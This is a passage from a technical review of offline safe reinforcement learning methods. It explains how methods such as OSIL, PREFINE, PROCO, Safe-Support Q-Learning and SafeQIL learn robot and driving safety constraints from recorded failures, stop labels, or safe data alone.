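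OSIL used a different reference algorithm, which exceeded the limit in three of the six tasks in the same benchmark, and by smaller margins. Burnwal and colleagues report that, across all six tasks, OSIL's policies were nearly 2.8 times better on cost than those of the best competing method. They also ran OSIL with the true costs instead of the inferred ones. The results were almost the same in the speed-limit tasks, but the true costs led to a better policy in PointCircle2. In the other two navigation tasks, policies trained with inferred costs still had low costs but earned less reward.

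### How many undesirable trajectories the methods need

Burnwal and colleagues trained OSIL on 5, 10, 20 and 50 undesirable trajectories in PointCircle2. Performance declined gradually as the set shrank, which they attribute to poorer coverage, but OSIL outperformed its competitors at every size. Small sets of failures also helped critics that learn from them directly, such as ConBaT's critic, which used 21 crashes, but those critics had labels marking the moment of failure.

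Errors in the labels also lowered OSIL's performance, and more errors lowered it further. OSIL still beat the other methods when a fifth of the undesirable set consisted of randomly chosen trajectories.

Mixing different kinds of bad behaviour was the most damaging change. In two tasks, none of the tested methods learned a safe policy after the researchers added trajectories that were undesirable only because they earned little reward. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a limited set of examples that covers all of these has too few that show danger. Real complaint records could have the same problem if they mix dangerous driving with slow or inconvenient driving.

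### Where the recorded violations came from

DSRL contains more than 75,000 simulated trajectories from 38 tasks. None of the violations in these experiments came from a real road, robot or chatbot user. For 29 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues trained safe RL agents and gradually raised or lowered the amount of constraint violation they allowed, which produced risky trajectories under loose limits and cautious ones under strict limits. They also kept the agents' actions fairly random throughout training to make the data more varied.

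The other nine tasks use MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which cars follow a rule-based driver model. The researchers varied the model's aggressiveness to get different levels of risk. These tasks come closest to the example of traffic offences, but neither SafeMIL nor OSIL used them. Every failure the two methods learned from therefore came from an RL agent in a simulator.

Unlike DEA-RRL's naive policies, these agents had a constraint, but someone still had to run them and let them violate it. The number of violations this took is unknown, but it is higher than the number in the datasets because a density filter, applied during and after collection, discarded trajectories whose total reward and total cost were close to those of many others.

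The filter spreads the data evenly over combinations of reward and cost, but this does not ensure that the data covers different ways to fail. Suppose one robot reverses into a hazard for 20 steps and another clips 20 hazards at speed. If their costs and rewards are similar, the filter may keep only one of the two trajectories. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded trajectories may not be redundant.

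Three optional filters let researchers imitate the defects of real data:

- One thins out the dataset. Most algorithms' policies had higher costs when they trained on less data.
- Another removes trajectories from a chosen range of reward and cost. Removing those with high reward and low cost leaves a "tempting" dataset in which high rewards come mostly with high costs. In one group of tasks, algorithms trained on such data usually produced riskier policies.
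- The last makes 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories look safe and successful. Some algorithms did much worse with this noise.

Burnwal and colleagues instead used the simulator's true costs to pick the undesirable trajectories, then deleted the costs before training. For SafeMIL, the undesirable trajectories came from the top quarter by cost and the safe ones from the bottom quarter, with nothing in between. OSIL's unlabelled set is more realistic because it includes borderline trajectories, which would be common in a dataset of ordinary driving.

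### Many safe trajectories and a few unsafe ones

Safe behaviour is usually much easier to record than unsafe behaviour, so *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) combines 100 safe trajectories with 20 unsafe ones. It starts from a policy that performs its task well but ignores safety, and adjusts that policy without further interaction with the environment.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Robot data rarely contain such pairs, because two recordings seldom pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE creates the missing half by sampling an action from the current policy in each recorded state. It assumes that an action from a safe trajectory is better than the sampled one, and that an action from an unsafe trajectory is worse. For each pair it minimises

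−log σ(β · [log(π(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s))])

Here a⁺ is the supposedly better action, a⁻ is the worse one, π_ref is the original policy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better action while halving that of the worse one. The expression in square brackets then rises from 0 to 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

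Verma and colleagues call the results counterfactual trajectories, but only the actions are new. The states stay as recorded, and no one runs the sampled actions to see where they lead. The method therefore adds comparisons but no new failures. Many of the comparisons are also mislabeled. The researchers found that the share of false labels fell from about 70% early in training to 62% later in one task, and from 54% to 38% in another. An additional term that imitates the safe trajectories keeps the policy stable despite these errors. Without it, the policy became overly cautious and its reward collapsed.

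They tested PREFINE on 12 DSRL tasks, none of them from MetaDrive. The averages below use the benchmark's scale, on which a cost above 1 breaks the limit:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| SafeDICE (an earlier imitation method) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
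| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE clearly made the policies safer, but the average reward fell by a quarter, and in one task by more than half. Verma and colleagues nevertheless write that it preserved expert-level performance.

Results stayed stable when the researchers varied the number of unsafe trajectories in two tasks. This could mean that 20 are plenty or that unsafe trajectories contribute little, and the researchers do not report results with none. Imitating the safe trajectories did much worse, but that method also did not start from the original policy, so the comparison does not show how much the unsafe trajectories helped.

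### Using a stop as a label

Supervisors create another kind of record when they press a robot's stop button. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, treat the stop as a label for the first unsafe step and spread its cost over the steps leading up to it.

Their method trains a sequence model to predict, from the episode so far, whether the episode will end in a stop. Each step's cost is how much it changes the prediction. Suppose a car drives for four steps before its supervisor stops it, and the predictions after these steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The first three steps get costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The last gets 0.2 plus the remaining 0.1, so that the costs add up to 1. The third step, perhaps a sudden lane change, gets the highest cost.

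Here the stop itself counts as the violation, so a supervisor who acts in time provides a label without a collision. This makes a stop more useful than in the datasets that Xue and colleagues describe, where an operator's intervention left a dead end labelled as safe. Their own method, PROCO, is for data with no recorded violations.

However, a safety critic that added up the remaining redistributed costs would underestimate the danger just when it was greatest. Before the fourth step, for example, the sequence model predicts a 0.7 chance of a stop, but only 0.3 of the cost remains. That prediction would be a better signal for when to hand control to a recovery policy.

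The method cut violation rates roughly fivefold in two simulated tasks, driving on a highway and moving a robot arm around a hazard. The drop in reward was not statistically significant in the driving task, but with so few training runs the test could easily have missed a real loss. Moving the stops by up to 15 steps, or flipping a fifth of the safety labels, harmed this method less than it harmed the two alternatives that also used stop labels.

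Gelo and colleagues trained RL agents to earn reward without regard to safety, and a program, rather than a human supervisor, cut each recording at the first unsafe step. In the main driving test, half the data came from these agents and half from random actions, the same mixture as in DEA-RRL. Real supervisors' errors would probably be less regular than the simulated ones. A nervous supervisor might stop every fast approach, for example, and teach the model that speed alone is unsafe.

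Gelo and colleagues also warn that their method finds statistical associations, not causes, so it identifies risky situations but not necessarily the actions that created them. Bolla found a similar weakness in critics trained on a robot policy's failures.

### Failures missing from the record

Existing records cover only the failures that someone noticed and saved. A red-light camera catches offences at one junction but misses tailgating on the road leading to it. Its photographs also don't record the state and action at every step, which all of these methods need. A police report doesn't either, but a car that logs its own sensors and controls could supply them.

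SafeMIL and OSIL are particularly vulnerable to violations missing from the record. In the red-light example, suppose a fifth of the unlabelled trips include tailgating and none of the undesirable trips do. Any cost the network gives to tailgating raises only the unlabelled score, which increases the loss. Training therefore pushes that cost towards zero, and the policy keeps imitating tailgating. Adding more unlabelled trips would not help, because the error comes from the missing label.

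Burnwal and colleagues warn that if the dataset for OSIL lacks important kinds of undesirable behaviour, "the agent may fail to learn to avoid them". They add that people's choices about what counts as undesirable can introduce human biases into the policy.

Even a complete record of past failures would describe the failures of other agents. Human drivers crash because they are tired or distracted, while an automated car may brake for a shadow or fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Imitation limits this problem, because a policy that copies recorded drivers will mostly encounter situations those drivers also encountered. A safety critic for an RL agent doesn't get this benefit, because the agent will try actions that no recorded driver took.

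Researchers could measure the effect of these gaps in MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding count as violations. They could remove every trip with a collision from the undesirable set, train on the other two kinds of violation, and count how often the resulting policy collides. Repeating the test with an RL agent protected by a critic would show how much of the safety came from imitating drivers who rarely crashed.

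## Datasets with no violations: simulated failures and learning from safe data alone

A careful team may have no recorded violations, so its safety critic has no failures to learn from. The team can use knowledge from another source to make up for the missing failures, or it can stop trying to estimate risk and keep the agent close to behaviour that has been safe so far. PROCO, by Xue and colleagues, takes the first approach, combining a written description of the constraint with a learned model of the robot's movement to generate artificial violations. Two other methods from 2026, Safe-Support Q-Learning and SafeQIL, take the second.

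### How PROCO generates violations

PROCO needs a dataset of safe transitions and a sentence or two describing the constraint. It then works in six steps:

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm keeps the five with the lowest error on a fifth of the data that it held back from training.
2. A large language model turns the description of the constraint into a short Python function that labels any state safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the description.
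3. The function has to pass a check against the recorded data. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.
4. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts inside the learned model, with random noise added to its actions for variety.
5. The algorithm keeps the simulated trajectories that contain a violation and discards the rest.
6. Recorded and simulated transitions together train a critic for the reachability value, which reflects the worst moment still to come.

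The policy and its reward estimates train only on recorded transitions, so errors in the simulated data can affect the policy only through the safety critic.

The language model's prompt explains what each number in the robot's observation means. In one navigation task, Push2, the robot is unsafe if it is within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar, and it senses both with a simulated radar. Xue and colleagues wanted a function that would label between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. OpenAI's o4-mini needed three attempts:

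| Attempt | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe data labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

The function must also recognise every violation in a set of at most 100 unsafe transitions, if the team has any. In a task where a walking robot must stay below a speed limit, the first function set its threshold 5% below the limit and still missed two of 100 violations. The observation contains only the speed at the end of each time step, so the robot can break the limit during a step and slow down before the measurement. A 10% margin missed one violation, and the language model then widened it to 15%. The critic never trains on these 100 transitions. A team without them could measure how much of its safe data the function rejects, but it would probably not have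 found the problem with the speed readings.

### Why a stricter rule makes dead ends easier to find

Looking for violations in a learned model is an older idea. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. To avoid a collision, the driver only has to look as far ahead as the time the car needs to stop. The paper's algorithm simulates ten steps from states the agent has visited and penalises trajectories that reach an unsafe state.

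They also calculate the penalty needed to make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a dead end that lasts at most 10 steps requires a penalty of about 0.11 for every step after the violation. A dead end of 100 steps requires 1.73, because the agent can collect more reward before it fails.

On four simulated robots, the method earned similar or better rewards than SQRL and the model-free version of Recovery RL, with a fraction of the violations. But the agent learned online and began with random actions, so it still had to fail. Xue and colleagues apply the idea to a fixed dataset. They keep the assumption that every dead end leads to a violation within a limited number of steps, and they prove a lower bound on the critic's value in a dead end:

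Q(s,a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ) · h_min + γᵗ · E[h(s_t)] − γᵗ · t · K · δ

- h_min is the label of a safe state, a negative number.
- t is the number of steps until the expected violation is greatest.
- E[h(s_t)] is the expected label at that step, which is positive if a violation is likely.
- δ limits the learned model's error per step.
- K converts an error in the predicted states into an error in the expected label.

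A positive value identifies a dead end. The bound falls as δ grows. It also falls as t grows, because discounting weakens the warning at each step and the model's errors accumulate. A team can't easily improve a model that has no data on failure, but it can reduce t by moving the boundary of the unsafe region closer to the robot.

Suppose a supervisor stops a robot 40 cm from an obstacle. The robot was moving 10 cm per step and would have hit the obstacle four steps later, whatever it did. Label safe states −1 and unsafe ones +1, let γ be 0.9, and suppose the model's predictions are wrong 10% of the time at each step (δ = 0.1, K = 2). The table shows the critic's value for the last recorded state under different rules:

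| Region the rule calls unsafe | Steps to a violation | Value with an exact model | Guaranteed value with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | 4 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Within 10 cm | 3 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Within 20 cm | 2 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Within 30 cm | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

If only contact counts as a violation, the guarantee fails, although the critic might still find the dead end. With a 30 cm margin, the guarantee holds comfortably, and the recursion propagates the violation back along the recorded approach, as it would after a real collision.

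The margin matters even more in practice because PROCO's simulated trajectories are only one step long by default. One step from the last recorded state takes the robot to 30 cm from the obstacle, so only the strictest rule in the table would be violated. But a wider margin also takes away space the robot could have used. In Push2, the accepted rule keeps the robot 0.45 metres from each hazard, so it can no longer pass between two hazards 0.8 metres apart, which the original description would have allowed.

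PROCO adds a second kind of caution by counting a transition as unsafe if any of its five models predicts a violation. Thomas and colleagues tried something similar but found that averaging the predictions worked better, probably because relying on the worst one made their online agent too cautious to explore.

### Results with no violations and with a few

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and five with a speed limit. They took trajectories from a modified version of Liu and colleagues' public collection and deleted all the unsafe data except 100 transitions per task, which they kept to check the cost function. They then added PROCO to three existing offline methods, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. FISOR is Zheng and colleagues' feasibility-guided diffusion method. LSPC trains a generative model to propose safe actions and searches for the most rewarding of them.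 CAPS trains a policy that offers several actions and picks one that meets the cost limit.

Rewards are scaled so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. Costs are per episode, divided by ten, and a policy counts as safe on a task if its scaled cost is at most 1.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
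| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Without PROCO, FISOR had the highest cost of these methods, more than twice that of plain imitation. With no violations to learn from, its policy optimized only for reward. Adding PROCO reduced that cost by a factor of 18.

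The safest policies also earned little reward. FISOR with PROCO had a reward below 0.1 in nine of the 17 tasks. It also still violated constraints. Its scaled cost of 0.60 means six units of cost per episode, while the method's formal goal is zero.

Xue and colleagues also prove that, however inaccurate the learned model is, adding PROCO lowers the critic's value for a recorded state only if the value stays positive. They conclude that PROCO will not make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. But a more cautious critic does not guarantee safer behaviour. On the Walker2d speed-limit task, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. On Hopper, it raised LSPC's cost from 2.19 to 5.86.

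The ablations used FISOR with PROCO and changed one part at a time:

| Version | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No request for a stricter cost function | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No check of the cost function against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| No learned model | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Recorded states keep their original labels | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
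| Simulated data also trains the policy and reward estimates | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Without a learned model, relabelling the recorded data with the strict function reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the complete method's improvement. A team could therefore get most of the benefit by writing a rule with a generous safety margin and applying it to its existing recordings. Adding the simulated violations roughly halved the remaining cost.

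Repeatedly checking the function also lowered the average cost, from 1.45 with no rounds of feedback to 1.35 with at most one, 0.90 with at most five and 0.60 with at most ten. Functions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as o4-mini's, but DeepSeek R1's led to a cost of 0.97. Xue and colleagues point out that a human expert could write the function instead.

In another test, the researchers restored a random 10% of the deleted unsafe data. Across three random selections, FISOR's average cost stayed between 6.75 and 7.05, while FISOR with PROCO stayed between 0.73 and 0.76, so a small share of violations was far from enough for FISOR alone. PROCO's cost rose moderately as the researchers restored more unsafe data. They suspect this happened because the policy also imitated unsafe actions. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they mixed collisions into their navigation data. With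 all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still made the policy safer but also reduced its reward, so it was no longer clearly the better choice.

The benefit depends on the algorithm that uses the critic. Xue and colleagues also gave simulated violations to three methods that limit average cost instead of trying to avoid every violation. Their average costs fell from 17.58 to 4.33, from 8.66 to 3.08 and from 3.37 to 2.95, but all three remained well above the limit of 1.

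### Predicting what happens where there is no data

PROCO's model has to predict how a robot enters a region that no recording shows, and such predictions can be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but left out recordings of the car entering one of them. When they used the model to simulate the car driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A critic trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the area is harmless.

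Using several networks helps only if they disagree. PROCO's five networks learn from the same data, so they could all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar region. The proof that PROCO detects every dead end assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions, and violation-free data cannot confirm that assumption near a failure.

PROCO's cost function determines what counts as a violation, which helps because the model then only has to predict the approach to an obstacle, not the collision. If the dataset shows how the robot moves across open floor, the model can probably predict one more step towards a wall. Predicting whether a nudged bottle will topple is much harder if no recording shows a robot touching one.

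In Xue and colleagues' tests, errors quickly became harmful as the simulated trajectories got longer. The average cost rose from 0.60 with one step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five, even though looking further ahead should in theory reveal more dead ends. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the model was harder to learn. In CarButton2, for example, the cost rose from 0.99 to 13.28. In the speed-limit tasks, where the model was more accurate, no cost exceeded 0.47 even with five steps.

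The dataset may also have made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The agents that produced it did violate the constraints, and the researchers removed those violations from the data afterwards. Many of the remaining states probably come from just before or after a violation. If a supervisor always stopped a robot a metre from the nearest obstacle, the recorded states would be much further from the violations the model has to predict. The experiments also prevented no violations, since the simulated agents had already committed them.

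Seo and colleagues propose treating unreliable predictions as failures in their own right. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and measure how much their predictions differ for each state and action, after subtracting ordinary randomness. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the transition counts as a failure. The measure must consider the action as well as the predicted state, because a wrongly predicted state can look normal, like the car that jumped to safety.

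They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control the error rate. For example, a team could set the threshold so that at least 95% of familiar transitions fall below it. The critic then learns to avoid both known failures and places where the model is unreliable. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the resulting filter steered the robot back towards familiar situations before it failed. *When World Models Lie* (2026) updates the estimate of the model's error while the robot operates, and judges each action by the worst outcome consistent with that error. This method was safer than earlier filters in simulation and on hardware.

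### Staying within safe behaviour: Safe-Support Q-Learning

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) require that training never visit unsafe states, a stricter requirement than in most safe RL research. Their method has no safety critic and learns only about reward, from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states.

The behaviour policy can come from a hand-designed controller or from a network fitted to safe recordings. It doesn't have to perform well, but it does have to vary its actions, because the agent can improve only by comparing them. To limit the influence of actions the behaviour policy never takes, Lim and colleagues replace the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with an average weighted by that policy:

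target = r + γ · λ · ln Σ π_b(a|s′) · exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

The sum runs over all actions, π_b(a|s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in the next state, and λ controls how closely the agent follows that policy. After training, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The agent therefore favours actions that have both a reasonable probability under the behaviour policy and a good estimated reward.

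The method discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them. To avoid dividing by zero, Lim and colleagues give every action a small minimum probability in the formula. Suppose the behaviour policy turns left half the time and otherwise drives straight, so turning right gets the minimum probability, here 0.1%. The network estimates rewards of 1 for left, 2 for straight and, wrongly, 5 for right. The agent then turns right about 3% of the time with λ = 1 and about 42% of the time with λ = 0.5. The method's protection against untried actions therefore depends on λ and on the reward estimates for those actions.

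In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the agent learned a better policy than the one that supplied its data, and it learned faster and more steadily than with ordinary Q-learning. The estimated values of actions leading into holes stayed at zero, their initial value, because the agent never tried them. This is harmless in FrozenLake because the only reward is for reaching the goal, so zero is the lowest possible value. In a task with a reward of −1 for every step, zero would be the highest value, and only the link to the behaviour policy would keep the agent out of the holes.

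The other test was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. With discrete actions, the method reached the best possible performance, while most competing offline algorithms failed or were unstable. The pole also tilted less at the maximum return than it did with any competing method. With continuous actions, the method did poorly when the behaviour policy was fitted to a dataset, which Lim and colleagues attribute to errors in the fit. Some competitors did better in that setting by trying actions outside the data.

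This weakness affects teams that have only recordings, which is the case that matters most here. They have to fit a behaviour policy to the data, whereas a team with a good controller can write a safe one. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted policy may stray outside the safe set, so they use it only for offline training. Both test environments are also very simple, with safe regions that are easy to define.

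### Inferring the constraint from safe demonstrations: SafeQIL

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses an even harder case, in which nobody can state the constraint. Its method, SafeQIL, receives 40 human demonstrations per task and observes rewards but not costs. It assumes that states resembling the demonstrations are safe and others probably are not.

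A discriminator network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The less familiar a state looks, the more a penalty of log φ(s) replaces the task reward. The penalty is −0.1 for a state with φ = 0.9 and −4.6 for one with φ = 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one, which it would otherwise do whenever a shortcut looked rewarding. An agent that has entered unfamiliar states can still earn a good value by returning to familiar ones.

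Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks. They compared it with unconstrained SAC, an imitation method (SAC-GAIL) and a method that infers an explicit constraint (VICRL). The table gives the average cost per episode, with the reward in brackets:

| Task | SAC | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 49 (27.5) | 45 (7.2) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
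| PointCircle2 | 392 (58.8) | 34 (11.9) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| CarButton1 | 299 (19.5) | 98 (0.1) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| CarPush2 | 245 (1.5) | 88 (0.8) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced costs by between 30% and 93% compared with SAC. But the human demonstrators had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL in every task except PointCircle2. That task has the simplest constraint of the four, two boundaries the robot must not cross. In the two car tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative.

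In PointGoal1, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45, close to SAC's 49. Removing the limit on their value lowered the average cost slightly, to 29, but made it vary far more between runs. Both parts therefore seem to matter, though the evidence is limited because each version had only three runs.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, the balance between reward and cost generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrators changed their habits over several days of recording, so the larger datasets paired similar states with conflicting actions. If they are right, a small, consistent set of demonstrations would be better than a large one collected over many sessions.

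SafeQIL's demonstrations are free of violations, but its agent then trains online. The discriminator needs examples of undemonstrated states, which the agent supplies by visiting them. Some of those visits will be violations, and the agent receives no signal when they happen. On a real robot, the damage would occur during training instead of data collection.

### Dangerous or only unfamiliar

If every recording shows a robot passing a table on its left, the recordings are the same whether there is open floor or a staircase on the right. No method that learns only from them can determine whether turning right is dangerous. Safe-Support Q-Learning and SafeQIL discourage the turn in both cases. They lose a useful route if the floor is open, which may partly explain SafeQIL's low rewards.

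The same lack of information is more serious once the agent has left the states covered by the data. If something pushes the robot to the right of the table, it has to choose among several unfamiliar actions, and it can't learn from the data that falling down the stairs is worse than crossing the floor. A recovery policy needs to rank risky actions in these situations. SafeQIL can favour actions that lead back to demonstrated states, but it has to try actions to learn which ones do.

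A few recorded failures can show what is dangerous in the places they cover. Seo and colleagues use both labels for known failures and a measure of unfamiliarity, so their filter can learn that a staircase is dangerous even after the model has become familiar with it. PROCO can distinguish the staircase from open floor without a recorded fall, using a rule such as "stay 0.3 metres from any stairs".

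But that rule works only if the robot's observations show where the stairs are. Xue and colleagues restrict PROCO to robots that receive measurements such as distances and speeds. They report that current vision-language models can't write accurate enough cost functions for images, and that having one judge every recorded image would cost too much. A robot that relies on a camera would need human-labeled images or some real examples of failure.
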